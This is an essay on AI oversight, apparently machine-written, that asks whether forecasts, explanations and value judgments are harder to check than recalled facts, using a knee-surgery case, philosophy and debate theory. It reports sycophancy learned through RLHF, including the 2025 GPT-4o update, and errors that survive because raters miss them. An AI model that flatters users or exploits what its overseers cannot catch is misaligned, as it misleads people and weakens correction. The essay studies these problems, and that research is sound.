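# Does Oversight Get Harder in Kind as AI Outputs Move from Recall to Judgment?

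## Facts, forecasts, explanations and evaluations in AI advice

Oversight of an AI system means checking its outputs well enough to correct the system, train it, or trust it appropriately. A recall claim, such as a date or a published statistic, is simple to check in principle because anyone can compare it with a record. But *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) notes that people increasingly use AI systems for everyday advice, and advice also contains judgment claims, which are forecasts, explanations and evaluations that go beyond any record. An advisory AI is a system that gives a person a recommendation or assessment to act on. How people should supervise such systems depends a good deal on whether judgment claims just take more work to check than recall claims or are hard to check for a different reason.

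### Training on human ratings

Developers need oversight partly because they train on its results. OpenAI's description of its methods, quoted in Willison (2025), starts with a pre-trained model, which has learned to continue text, and fine-tunes it on examples of ideal responses. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually follows. Human raters see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developer uses many such choices to train a reward model, a second network that scores responses, and then adjusts the first model until its responses score higher.

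A common way to turn choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model. It makes the probability that a rater prefers response A to response B depend only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Suppose two answers are equally accurate, and 60 times in 100 raters pick the one that agrees with the user's opinion. That answer's fitted score is then higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, and training pushes the model towards agreement. The formula does not distinguish approval for being right from approval for being pleasant.

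Some rating errors are random, such as when a rater is tired or misreads the question, and these cancel out over enough ratings. Systematic errors push judgments the same way, so collecting more ratings from similar people only measures the error more precisely. Raters' preference for agreement is a systematic error. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) reviews the evidence for it, including an analysis of existing preference data by Sharma and colleagues, which found that responses matching a user's views were more likely to be preferred. In a preprint of the study of everyday advice, Cheng (2025) reported that participants who talked to sycophantic models, which flatter and over-agree, rated the responses as higher in quality and trusted the models more. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains how such a bias passes from the comparisons into the reward and then into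 the model. Roughly, if agreeable responses earn a higher average reward than other responses before this stage of training, the training makes them more common.

Something like this happened to ChatGPT's users in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model on the 25th and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The update had added a reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and OpenAI wrote, in a passage quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, that the changes weakened its primary reward signal. Users' clicks are cruder than the considered choices of paid raters, so the episode is weak evidence about careful rating, but it does show how quickly the advice users approve of can diverge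 from good advice.

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes the general worry. When a model trains on human approval, raters mark down the errors they notice, and training removes those. The errors that survive are concentrated among the ones reviewers are least likely to catch. The paper is about AI agents that do safety research, but the mechanism requires only that raters can mistake a wrong answer for a right one.

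Scalable oversight methods are meant to let people supervise AI on work they could not reliably check unaided. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) frames the problem as one of supervising systems that may be better than their supervisors at most of the relevant skills. In debate, as *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes it, two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a judge, who may be a person or a model, assesses the arguments instead of doing the task. In critique, a model describes the flaws in an output to help whoever must judge it. Task decomposition splits a hard question into easier ones, so that people can check the parts and use those results to judge the whole. Jan Leike, who has led work of this kind at OpenAI and Anthropic, said in a 2024 talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that a common premise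 in the field is that evaluating an answer should be easier than producing it. This is easy to believe for a program that must pass a set of tests, but less obvious for advice.

### Four claims about a knee

For example, a patient in her fifties might have a painful knee and a scan that shows a torn meniscus, one of the two pads of cartilage that cushion the joint. She asks an AI system whether to have an arthroscopic partial meniscectomy, a keyhole operation to trim away the torn part, and the system recommends it. Its reasons might include the following claims.

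| Claim | Type | What would check it | Who could check it | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "About 0.135% of these operations lead to an infection that needs more surgery." | Recall claim | Published hospital statistics | Anyone who can find and read them | At once |
| "You will have less pain in a year." | Forecast | Her pain scores before the operation and a year after | The patient, or a clinic that keeps the scores | In a year |
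| "The tear is causing your pain." | Explanatory claim | Examination, scans, the history of the injury; no single one settles it | A knee specialist, in part | Partly now, perhaps never fully |
| "The operation is worth it for you." | Evaluative claim | Clinical guidance, and what she herself cares about | A surgeon for some of it, the patient for the rest | Before the decision; hindsight helps only somewhat |

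The infection figure comes from Abram, Judge and colleagues (2018), *Adverse outcomes after arthroscopic partial meniscectomy*. Using English hospital records for 1997 to 2017, they counted 944 infections that needed surgery within 90 days of 699,965 operations. A checker can confirm this in minutes, but the claim has to specify which procedures it covers. An earlier pooled estimate for knee arthroscopy was 0.211%, from studies that often included more complex procedures, and an AI system could report either number correctly. The figure is also an average across a population in which women's odds of infection were less than half of men's, after adjustment for age, other illnesses and other factors. Reporting that the recorded rate is 0.135% is therefore a recall claim, but telling this patient "your risk is 0.135%" is a forecast, and probably too high.

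To check the forecast about pain, she mostly has to wait. Trials of the operation have patients rate their knee pain on a ten-point scale, among other measures that OrthoEvidence (2026) lists, and she could compare her rating today with her rating next year. By then she will have had the operation, so the check comes too late to protect her, though it may help the next patient. If the system had put the chance of improvement at 70%, checking that number would take results from many similar patients, not just hers. She also wants to know whether she will hurt less than she would without surgery, but she can't observe both outcomes, so the difference can only be estimated by comparing groups of patients. HealthDay's *Partial meniscectomy for degenerative tear shows no benefit at 10 years* (2026) describes a Finnish trial that compared the operation with sham surgery and found no benefit in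 symptoms or function at ten years.

The explanatory claim is harder to verify, because a scan can show that she has a tear but not that the tear hurts. A 2016 European consensus document, *Surgical management of degenerative meniscus lesions*, reports such tears in about 25% of people in their fifties and 45% of people in their seventies, based on a sample not selected for knee trouble. Even among patients who do have knee pain, a tear on a scan is weak evidence of the cause. *Association of MRI findings and expert diagnosis of symptomatic meniscal tear* compared scans with how confident expert physicians were that a tear was causing the symptoms. Scans showed a tear in 80% of the patients for whom the experts were highly confident, 87% where their confidence was medium, and 64% where it was low. Most of the knees that the experts suspected had some other problem therefore also had a tear.

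If the patient feels better in a year, the forecast was right, but the explanation may still have been wrong. Pain can ease with time, with exercises, or because she expects it to, and arthritis in the same joint can flare and subside. An overseer who scores only outcomes would reward a wrong explanation along with the correct forecast.

Whether surgery is "worth it for you" is partly a clinical question, and there is professional guidance to check that part against. In a statement of 30 April 2026, the British Association for Surgery of the Knee (BASK, 2026) advises against the operation as a first treatment for wear-and-tear damage in middle age and recommends starting with physiotherapy. It accepts surgery for selected patients whose tears came from an injury, and for some whose knees still catch on a loose flap of tissue after months of physiotherapy. If the AI system recommended surgery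 to our patient without asking how the tear arose or what she had already tried, a surgeon could identify that as bad advice the same day.

Guidance of this kind answers only part of the question. BASK says that surgeons must assess each patient individually, and it lists the type of tear, age and activity, the length and character of the symptoms, and the state of the joint as factors. How much she minds the pain and what she would give up for a chance of kneeling comfortably again are different sorts of consideration. A floor-layer and a retired teacher with identical knees and odds might choose differently without either being mistaken. Asking her afterwards whether she is glad of her choice gives some information, but people can be glad of a bad decision that happened to turn out well.

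### Crisp, fuzzy and hard to supervise

Researchers who work on oversight usually sort tasks by how well people can recognise success, which cuts across the four types of claim. Bowkis and colleagues, crediting Leike, describe a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy tasks. In their account, crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, have clear criteria of success, and experts reliably agree on them. Fuzzy tasks, such as deciding what a research paper implies, lack clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about whether an output is good. Leike's talk gives other examples of fuzzy tasks that are closer to a chatbot's daily work, such as judging which of two responses is less offensive, or whether a human came to harm during a long series of actions by an AI agent.

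A fuzzy task can be easy to check. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of recognising a bus in a photograph. Nobody can write down exactly what makes a patch of pixels a bus, but people almost always get it right, so a developer can train a model on their answers without much worry. They consider ordinary writing fuzzy but easy to supervise too, and think this explains why models already do it well.

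A task is hard to supervise when human judgment of the output is systematically flawed, whether or not anyone notices. The paper's historical example is the luminiferous aether, the medium through which nineteenth-century physicists thought light travelled. They were wrong but largely agreed with one another, so a survey of experts would not have revealed the error. Physicists gave up the idea only after the Michelson-Morley experiments of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. Agreement among judges is therefore poor evidence that a task is easy to supervise, just as disagreement does not prove that it is hard.

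Bowkis and colleagues apply the label to fuzzy tasks, but people can misjudge crisp work too. They list compelling but false mathematical proofs among the errors of current models, and a hurried reader may accept one. Unlike a fuzzy task, a proof has an agreed standard, which a patient reader or a proof-checking program can apply.

In the knee example, the infection rate is crisp. The forecast becomes crisp once someone specifies the exact wording ("at least two points lower on the ten-point scale") and the year has passed. The other two claims are fuzzy, but whether they are also hard to supervise is a separate, empirical question. Still, Leike reports in *Alignment is not solved* that his team spent a good part of 2025 on hard fuzzy tasks without making much progress. His best guess is that the fuzzy tasks for which the team has labels do not benefit from extra reasoning, which would make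 them poor tests of methods that add reasoning.

### Two tests

One can ask of any claim: does more effort shrink the overseer's error towards zero? Suppose *n* raters score the same answer, each of them off by a shared amount *b* plus independent noise with variance σ². The expected squared error of their average is

$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

Adding raters reduces the second term but not the first. Other measures, such as more time, better training or an AI critic, might reduce *b* itself. Oversight gets harder in degree if enough time, skill or help can bring the whole error towards zero, and in kind if some error remains no matter how much of these is added.

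The online essay *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* treats oversight mostly as a problem of limited human labour. It argues that people would eventually understand almost any single action of an early powerful AI system if they investigated for long enough, but that the system takes a great many actions and a developer can devote only limited labour to each. On this view, scalable oversight is a way of getting better checks in less time. The essay allows for actions so subtle that checking one would use up the whole project's budget, which makes the check impossible in practice. But its examples come from software, where a reviewer is looking for a hidden vulnerability that either is there or is not. It is less clear what a reviewer with unlimited time would look for in a judgment such as "the operation is worth it for you".

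That difficulty calls for another test, which is whether there is a standard by which the overseer could be wrong. The formula depends on such a standard because *b* is the distance from the right answer. Without a right answer, *b* has no value, so effort can't reduce it. In his talk, Leike openly assumes that the ground truth, the answer that would settle the matter, exists even though overseers usually can't access it.

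The standard for the infection rate is the hospital record, and the standard for the forecast is the pain score a year later. The explanation presumably has a standard too, because something in or around the joint is causing the pain, even if no surgeon can ever identify it. The evaluation has several possible standards: the BASK guideline, what the patient wants today, what she would want if she understood all the odds, or how she feels about the decision in five years. These can conflict. An overseer who marks the recommendation down might be right by the guideline but wrong by the patient's settled wishes, and someone would first have to decide which of the two counts.

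## Philosophical arguments about checking explanations and value judgments

Nobody can look up whether a torn meniscus is causing a particular patient's pain, and waiting a year won't settle it either. Philosophers of science have several arguments for why explanations can't be settled in these ways, and some imply that no amount of checking would be enough. The Finnish trial comparing real with sham surgery is a useful test of how far these arguments hold in practice.

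### Why explanations are hard to test

In *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906), the physicist Pierre Duhem argued that no hypothesis in physics predicts anything by itself. To get a prediction O out of a hypothesis H, a physicist has to add assumptions A about the instruments, the conditions of the experiment and a good deal of other physics. If O then fails to appear, it follows only that H and A are not both true:

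$$(H \wedge A) \rightarrow O, \qquad \neg O, \qquad \text{therefore } \neg(H \wedge A)$$

Astronomers ran into this problem twice in the nineteenth century. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted, Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory and attributed the deviation to an unseen planet, which observers found in 1846 and named Neptune. When Mercury strayed as well, he proposed another unseen planet, but it did not exist. Einstein showed in 1915 that the fault lay in Newton's theory. The logic was the same in both cases, and Duhem thought that scientists have to rely on what he called good sense to decide which assumption to give up.

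W. V. Quine, in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), extended the point from physics to all knowledge. He argued that a person can hold on to any statement by changing enough of her other beliefs. Philosophers call the general problem underdetermination, meaning that the evidence fits more than one explanation. Larry Laudan replied in 1990 that Quine had shown only that people can save any hypothesis, not that they can do so reasonably. Laudan seems right, since Le Verrier's second planet became harder to defend each time astronomers failed to see it. But when an AI system's explanation fails a test, someone can usually save it by revising an assumption, and an overseer needs knowledge of the field to judge whether the revision is fair.

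A different obstacle is that a patient who has surgery never learns how she would have fared without it. The statistician Paul Holland put this in general form in *Statistics and Causal Inference* (1986). If *Y*(1) is patient *i*'s outcome with the operation and *Y*(0) her outcome without it, the effect on her is

$$\tau_i = Y_i(1) - Y_i(0)$$

Holland called the impossibility of observing both terms the fundamental problem of causal inference. A more precise pain scale would not help.

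He saw two ways around it. Sometimes an investigator can assume that the same thing would happen again under the same conditions, as when someone flips a switch back and forth and watches the lamp. Doctors can similarly alternate a painkiller with a placebo in the same patient, but they can't do this with surgery that removes cartilage, because the surgeon can't put it back. The alternative is to stop trying to estimate the effect on one individual and assign many patients to treatments at random. The difference between the groups' average outcomes is then an unbiased estimate of the average effect.

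People tend to accept whichever available explanation best accounts for the evidence. In *Laws and Symmetry* (1989), Bas van Fraassen objected that this compares only the explanations somebody has thought of, so the winner may be the best of a bad lot. To infer that the winner is true, one needs some reason to believe that the truth was among the candidates. Peter Lipton replied in 1993 that scientists use background theories to rank hypotheses, so if their rankings are reliable, those theories must be mostly true, and scientists must already have been able to think of true theories. This reply is more convincing for chemistry than for research on chronic pain. Van Fraassen's objection also applies when a person picks the better of two explanations written by AI systems, because both could be wrong.

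### What a sham operation could check

Surgeons had seemingly good evidence for meniscus surgery before anyone ran a sham-controlled trial of it. Sihvonen, Paavola and colleagues (2020) note in *Arthroscopic partial meniscectomy for a degenerative meniscus tear* that proponents pointed to patients having less pain and better function afterwards. The explanation for why surgery would help is also intuitive, and one patient's version of it became the title of an interview study, *‘Obviously, because it’s a tear it won’t necessarily mend itself’*.

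The Finnish team recruited 146 patients aged 35 to 65 at five hospitals. All had had symptoms for more than three months, and their tears were visible both on a scan and through the arthroscope. Surgeons inspected every patient's joint. During the operation, patients were randomly assigned either to have the tear trimmed or to have the surgeon only imitate the sounds and sensations of trimming it and keep them in the room for just as long. Both groups got the same walking aids and home exercises. Neither the patients nor the people who cared for them and assessed them afterwards knew which operation each patient had received.

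At twelve months both groups were much better. *Arthroscopic partial meniscectomy versus sham surgery for a degenerative meniscal tear* (2013) reports that pain after exercise, rated from 0 to 10, fell by 3.1 points after real surgery and 3.3 after the sham. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.9 to 0.7. The investigators had decided beforehand that an improvement of less than 2 points would not matter to patients, so the trial found no benefit and ruled out an average benefit large enough to matter. The same was true of the two questionnaires about symptoms and function.

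After five years, the groups still reported similar pain. X-rays showed that arthritis had progressed in 72% of the surgery group and 60% of the sham group, although that difference could have been due to chance. HealthDay reported that by ten years, 12% of the surgery group had had a knee replacement or an operation to realign the shin bone, compared with 4% of the sham group. Each group had about seventy people, so those percentages represent only a handful of patients.

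A surgeon who watched only her own patients would have seen most of them improve and concluded that trimming the tear had worked. Comparison with the sham group exposed the mistake. To avoid misreading its own data, the team also had a statistician give the writing committee the five-year results with the groups labelled A and B. The committee agreed in writing on what it would conclude under either labelling before anyone revealed which group had had surgery. Two members who had already seen the data took no part in the interpretation.

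Duhem's problem still applied, though. Strictly, the trial tested only whether trimming helps. Concluding that the tear was not causing the pain requires assuming that trimming removes whatever about the tear was painful. A defender of the old explanation could say that a trimmed meniscus hurts as much as a torn one, or that the trial enrolled the wrong patients. Surgeons made a version of the second argument, holding that the operation helps people whose knees catch or lock. *Patient-reported symptoms and changes up to 1 year after meniscal surgery* describes a separate analysis of those patients, in which real surgery also did no better than the sham. At five years, catching and locking were 18 percentage points more common in the surgery group.

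Defenders of the surgery can also argue that it works for tears caused by an injury, which the Finnish trial excluded. Experts still disagree about this. The British surgeons' association accepts surgery for some of these patients. Teppo Järvinen, one of the trial's senior investigators, said in a 2026 interview, *Arthroscopic Partial Meniscectomy Provided No Benefit Over Placebo Surgery*, that the distinction between these tears and the kind the trial studied is increasingly hard to support. He cited two randomised trials in which surgery had no meaningful advantage over exercise. Defenders can still revise their claim, but each revision so far has been testable, which supports Laudan more than Quine.

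Järvinen also said that tears are often incidental and that researchers should now look for the underlying causes of knee pain in these patients. If he is right, this is a fair example of van Fraassen's bad lot. For decades the torn meniscus was the best available explanation, but the true one may not have been among those considered. The trial could rule out an explanation but could not provide a better one.

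The check was also slow. Recruitment began in December 2007 and the one-year results came out in December 2013. But it was possible, and for patients as a group it went a long way towards answering a causal question that looking at scans had not settled.

### From the group to one patient

An average effect of zero does not show whether surgery helped any one patient. The average would be zero if surgery made no difference to anybody, but also if it lowered pain by two points for half the patients and raised it by two points for the rest. The averages cannot distinguish these cases because nobody knows which patients in the surgery group would have improved without surgery.

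Researchers have looked for traits that identify the patients who benefit. *An individualized decision between physical therapy or surgery for patients* (Noorduyn, van de Graaf and colleagues, 2022) used a Dutch trial that had randomly assigned 321 patients over 45 to surgery or physical therapy. The study tested eight traits, including age, weight for height, pain and the state of the joint on an X-ray, at three, twelve and 24 months. None predicted at all three times who would do better with surgery. Six of the 24 tests met the study's threshold for a promising result, but the threshold was loose enough that two or three would be expected to meet it by chance.

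Age looked the most promising, since older patients seemed to gain relatively more from surgery at both 12 and 24 months. But the cut-off age was 49 at 12 months and 53 at 24 months, so a 51-year-old patient would get opposite recommendations depending on which time point she cared about.

Surgeons have not reliably predicted who will benefit from surgery. In *Can even experienced orthopaedic surgeons predict who will benefit from surgery*, van de Graaf, Bloembergen and colleagues (2019) collected 3,880 predictions from 194 orthopaedic surgeons about test cases based on real patients. The surgeons correctly identified those who would benefit from an operation only half the time, the Lincoln Daily News reported, and experienced knee surgeons did no better than the others. Statistical models for predicting which physical therapy patients would later have surgery were also too inaccurate to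 use, according to *In patients eligible for meniscal surgery who first receive physical therapy*.

Larger trials might yet find a reliable marker, which would let an overseer say more about patients like her. But however narrow the group becomes, the result is still an average over people who resemble her. If an AI system tells her "the tear is causing your pain," the best available check tests a claim about many similar patients rather than the claim about her knee.

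### Whether a value judgment has anything to be right about

Philosophers disagree about whether there is even a fact to check in a value judgment such as "the operation is worth it for you". A. J. Ayer held in *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936) that a sentence such as "stealing is wrong" expresses disapproval rather than stating a fact, much as if the speaker had said the word "stealing" in a tone of horror. He thought that arguments about values are really about the facts of the case, and that two people who agree on all the facts but still differ have no further arguments to offer.

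If Ayer was right, an overseer can still check much of a recommendation, because most recommendations rest on factual premises. The rest is an attitude, which can't be mistaken in the way a forecast can.

Ayer's case depended on the principle that a statement has factual meaning only if experience could bear on whether it is true. Critics soon noticed that experience does not seem to bear on whether the principle itself is true. Peter Geach raised a more lasting difficulty in 1965. Someone who says "if lying is wrong, then getting your little brother to lie is wrong" has not expressed disapproval of anything, yet the sentence makes sense and people can reason with it. Later philosophers in Ayer's tradition have worked out elaborate replies, but whether these answers succeed is still in dispute.

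Moral realists think that value judgments state facts, and one of their central arguments concerns checking. Gilbert Harman asked in *The Nature of Morality* (1977) why moral beliefs don't get tested by observation as physics does. When a physicist sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber, the best explanation of what she sees includes a proton. When a passer-by sees children setting fire to a cat and judges it wrong, her upbringing is enough to explain the judgment, and the actual wrongness seems to add nothing to the explanation.

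Nicholas Sturgeon replied in 1985 that moral facts do explain things. For example, a historian might say that an antislavery movement arose in one place rather than another partly because slavery was worse there. Sturgeon conceded that moral principles yield no predictions without background assumptions, but as Duhem had shown, neither do the principles of physics. This answers the charge that moral claims are uniquely untestable. It helps an overseer less, because overseers need to agree on the background assumptions, and in ethics people often disagree about exactly those.

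A more modest approach is to check advice against the goals of the person who receives it. Immanuel Kant distinguished commands that apply only to someone who wants a certain end from commands that apply regardless of what anyone wants, and much everyday advice is of the first kind. If the patient wants less pain next year and no further operations, the Finnish trial counts against surgery whether or not Ayer was right about value judgments. An evaluator can then assess the advice using forecasts of its results and a statement of the patient's priorities.

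That works unless her goals are unclear or in conflict. Peter Railton suggested in *Moral Realism* (1986) that what is good for a person is what she would want herself to want if she had full information and were thinking clearly. This gives the evaluation a standard, but nobody can consult the fully informed patient, so the standard is another unobservable counterfactual of Holland's type. Another problem arises when the adviser can influence her goals. A system that persuades her that she has always minded the pain terribly, and then recommends an operation, would pass a check against what she says she wants.

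### Moral advice and moral experts

Some advice is moral in a stricter sense. A daughter might ask an AI system whether it would be wrong to move her confused father into a care home against his wishes. She could check what the system tells her about dementia and the home, but it is harder to see how she could check whether it is good at telling right from wrong.

Sarah McGrath developed this point in papers of 2008 and 2011. Someone who knows nothing about meteorology can find out whether a forecaster is reliable by keeping a record of when it rains. Rain is an independent check because seeing it requires no skill at forecasting. Contested moral questions seem to have no comparable check. To decide whether a supposed moral expert has been right in the past, the daughter has to use her own moral judgment, which is what she hoped to improve. McGrath's point is that we have trouble identifying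 people with better moral judgment, not that there are no such people.

An overseer can check some parts of moral judgment, such as whether a system contradicts itself, gets the facts wrong, or changes its answer when someone swaps the names of the parties. These tests catch some systems that give bad moral advice, but a system could pass all of them and still have terrible values.

*Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (Alison Hills, 2009) raises a separate worry. In Hills's example, Eleanor, who enjoys meat, starts to wonder whether eating it is wrong, asks a trustworthy friend, and simply believes the answer. Hills accepts that Eleanor may now know that eating meat is wrong, but argues that she lacks moral understanding. On Hills's account, moral understanding consists of the abilities to follow an explanation of why something is wrong, put it in one's own words, and draw the right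 conclusion in a similar case where the reasons differ a little. Being told the answer does not give Eleanor these abilities.

This matters for oversight, whatever one thinks of Eleanor, because someone who accepts a conclusion without the reasons for it cannot notice when the next piece of advice is wrong. The point also suggests a way to test a system without settling the moral question, which is to check whether people who have consulted it are better at explaining their view and applying it to new cases.

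Paulina Sliwa argued in *In Defense of Moral Testimony* (2012) that there is nothing especially wrong with relying on other people's moral judgment. People constantly ask friends whether they have been unfair, often because they suspect that their own interests are distorting their view, and this is usually to their credit. She argued that examples like Eleanor's seem troubling for other reasons, such as the question being so controversial that it is unclear whether the friend knows the answer. The daughter's case supports Sliwa's view, since the daughter has reason to distrust her own judgment about a decision that would make her life easier. But Sliwa's defence works best when the person asking already has good grounds for trusting the adviser. People acquire those grounds with a friend by seeing how the friend behaves over many years. This leaves open McGrath's question of how anyone acquires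 them for a stranger or an AI system.

### How a novice can choose between experts

The same question arises outside ethics whenever someone has to decide whether to believe an expert who knows more than they do. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the standard treatment, Alvin Goldman imagined a novice listening to two experts who contradict each other and listed five kinds of evidence she could use to decide between them.

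A novice comparing two experts can start with their arguments. Goldman distinguished esoteric statements, which only people with training can assess, from exoteric ones, which anyone can. When the premises are esoteric, the novice can only judge how the exchange goes, for example whether one expert answers every objection while the other keeps changing the subject. That is some evidence of who knows more, but an expert can learn to fake it, and a fluent speaker will look good whether or not he is right.

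She can also count how many other experts agree with each side, but the numbers mean less than they appear to. Goldman's example was a guru whose followers believe whatever he says. If the guru asserts a claim *H*, the evidence added by a follower *F* depends on the ratio

$$\frac{P(F \text{ agrees} \mid H \text{ is true})}{P(F \text{ agrees} \mid H \text{ is false})}$$

Followers who would agree whether a claim is right or wrong have a ratio of 1, so their agreement adds no evidence, even if there are ten thousand of them. Agreement counts only to the extent that the others would have noticed a mistake. Ten copies of one AI model are in much the same position as the followers, and different models that learned from similar data may not be much better.

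The third kind of evidence is credentials and other experts' endorsements of the two. To rely on these, the novice has to decide whether to trust the people who gave them, which is the same problem again. She can also look for conflicts of interest, such as a surgeon's earning more by operating. But a bias shared by a whole profession gives her no reason to prefer either expert, and there are some biases she cannot detect.

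Goldman put most hope in track records. An astronomer's prediction of an eclipse is esoteric when he makes it, because a novice can't calculate one herself. On the day of the eclipse, she can check the prediction by looking up. Enough successes show that he knows something she doesn't, even if she never learns his method. Elizabeth Anderson was more optimistic about the other sources of evidence. She argued in 2011 that on a question such as climate change, an ordinary person with an internet connection can find out fairly easily who the relevant experts are, whether they are honest and whether they agree.

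Track records are a good way to check forecasts. They are only partly useful for checking explanations, as the surgeons' satisfied patients show. McGrath's argument suggests that no observable event may ever test an evaluation the way the day of a predicted eclipse tests the prediction.

Economists have described a similar problem for buyers. In *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973), Michael Darby and Edi Karni used the term "credence qualities" for qualities of a good that customers cannot judge even after using it. Their example was the removal of an appendix, which is worth doing only if the appendix is diseased. The patient feels the same afterwards whether or not it was. A firm that both diagnoses the problem and sells the cure can profit by recommending too much, and competition does not remove the incentive because customers can't tell which firms are cheating them.

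Meniscus surgery fits the description closely, since patients in the Finnish trial improved about as much whether or not the surgeon had treated anything. But Darby and Karni's dishonest repairman knows that the part was fine, whereas most surgeons presumably believed in the operation, so removing the incentive to cheat would not have helped. The same could be true of an AI adviser that is not trying to deceive anyone but has learned a mistaken consensus.

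Darby and Karni thought credence qualities could be checked, but only with costly information beyond what normal use supplies, which would make this a problem of degree. That holds for a diseased appendix, which a pathologist can examine, and for the average effect of trimming a meniscus, which a randomised trial can measure.

### The case against a sharp divide

There are several reasons to doubt that facts are easy to check, explanations harder and values hardest. Hilary Putnam argued in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2002) that facts and values are entangled. Calling a teacher cruel both describes and criticises him, and someone who didn't understand why cruelty is bad would have trouble applying the word to new cases. Scientists also rely on values such as simplicity and coherence when they choose between theories that fit the data. Putnam's opponents answer that one can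 always split "cruel" into a neutral description and an attitude. Putnam accepted that distinguishing facts from values is often useful, and objected only to treating them as completely separate.

For example, the meniscus trial's conclusion that surgery brought no relevant benefit depends on what counts as relevant, which the investigators set at 2 points for pain and at 15.5 and 11.5 points for the two questionnaires. At ten years the surgery group was 0.86 points worse for pain and 9.4 and 5.1 points worse on the questionnaires. These differences are too small to matter by the trial's thresholds, but Järvinen describes a consistent pattern of worse outcomes. The two interpretations differ partly for statistical reasons and partly over how much discomfort is worth caring about, and anyone who checks the claim "surgery has no benefit" has to take a position on that second question.

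Some factual questions also have a definite answer that nobody can check. An exact number of people heard a certain speech in 1381, but if nobody counted them, no amount of effort will recover that number. Philosophers of science disagree about how common such cases are. Carol Cleland has argued that past events usually leave many traces, so investigators can often find a smoking gun. Derek Turner has replied that time also destroys traces, and that scientists can sometimes tell that the ones they need are gone.

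Many value judgments are easy. People don't need a theory of value to know that advice to operate on the wrong knee is bad. A developer could use almost anyone's judgments to train a model to avoid errors like that.

*LLM verification* (2025) goes further and largely reverses the usual order. It argues that checking takes little effort when the ground truth is human judgment and much more when the ground truth is in the world. One can check whether a paragraph reads clearly by asking readers, because clarity depends on how the paragraph strikes them, but whether a drug works doesn't depend on what people think of it. The argument is right about clarity, but it applies to advice only if the standard for good advice is what people think when they read it. Users' approval of flattering answers is a reason to think that the standard is something else.

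Perhaps hard-to-verify tasks are too varied to be covered by a single question. Cleo Nardo, writing on the forum LessWrong, compares dividing tasks into "easy-to-verify" and "hard-to-verify" to dividing birds into ravens and non-ravens. Ravens have a lot in common, but non-ravens include everything from penguins to hummingbirds. On this view, tasks may be hard to verify for several unrelated reasons, and a method that addresses one may not help with the others.

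*Benchmarking Real Work* distinguishes tasks where the goal is unclear from tasks where the goal is clear but it is hard to tell whether it has been met. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* lists five properties that make it easier to train an AI system on a task: everyone agrees on what a good solution is, checking a solution takes seconds, many solutions can be checked at once, the result of the check correlates closely with quality, and the check can rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them.

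The claims about the knee therefore need different checks. We can check the forecast by waiting for the outcome or by looking at a record of past forecasts, while testing the explanation required a sham group. None of these checks would help with "worth it for you" until someone establishes what the patient wants.

The first property on the list is called "objective truth" but is defined as everyone agreeing. People can agree on something false, as physicists once did about the aether. Surgeons, judging by how often they operated, seem to have agreed wrongly that trimming a torn meniscus helped, and a model trained on their opinions would have learned to recommend it.

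## Formal theories of oversight and what they ask of the human judge

Theories of scalable oversight usually start from the fact that checking an answer can be much easier than finding one. For example, a puzzle might list thirty whole numbers and ask for a selection that adds up to 10,000. There are over a billion possible selections, and no known method stays fast on every such puzzle as the lists get longer. But anyone with a calculator can check a proposed selection in about a minute.

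In computer science, P is the class of yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve quickly, and NP is the class for which an algorithm can quickly check a proof that the answer is yes. "Quickly" means in polynomial time, so the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) compares the two classes to two ways of training an AI system. If people can do a task themselves, a system can learn by imitating them. If they can't do the task but can recognise success, as with a robot doing a backflip, a system can learn from their judgments of its attempts.

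Checking gets harder if an expert claims that no selection from the list adds up to 10,000. The checker has no particular selection to add up, and working alone might have to try them all. A second expert who wants to prove the first one wrong can help, because the checker can ask that expert for a selection that works. If a capable, motivated opponent can't produce one, there probably isn't one.

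### How debate narrows a question

Debate builds on this use of an opponent. In the 2018 proposal, two AI systems each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A human judge then decides which system gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

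In an example from the paper, someone asks where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. Each player attacks the point where they think the other is weakest, so the debate never covers the beaches or the price of flights. A player who changes the subject loses. If Alice now proposed Hawaii, she would be conceding that she had no answer to Bali. The full case for a destination is a huge tree of points and counterpoints, and the judge sees only one path through it. That path is good evidence about the whole tree only if both players are strong enough to pick the right branch each time.

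Counting prime numbers shows this narrowing more exactly. Suppose Alice says that there are seven primes from 0 to 15, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). The rules require her to say how many are in each half of the range. If she correctly puts four in the lower half, she has to claim three in the upper half, where there are only two, and Bob points to that half. She splits it again and has to include the extra prime in one of the new halves. After four splits she might be left claiming that 15 is prime, and the judge only has to notice that 15 is three times five. A debate about all the numbers with up to 100 binary digits would take about 100 splits, although there are roughly 10³⁰ such numbers.

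The main theorem generalises this. If *H* is the judge's rule for deciding who won and *q* is the question, Alice can win with perfect play when

$$\exists x_0 \, \forall x_1 \, \exists x_2 \cdots \; H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \ldots) = 1$$

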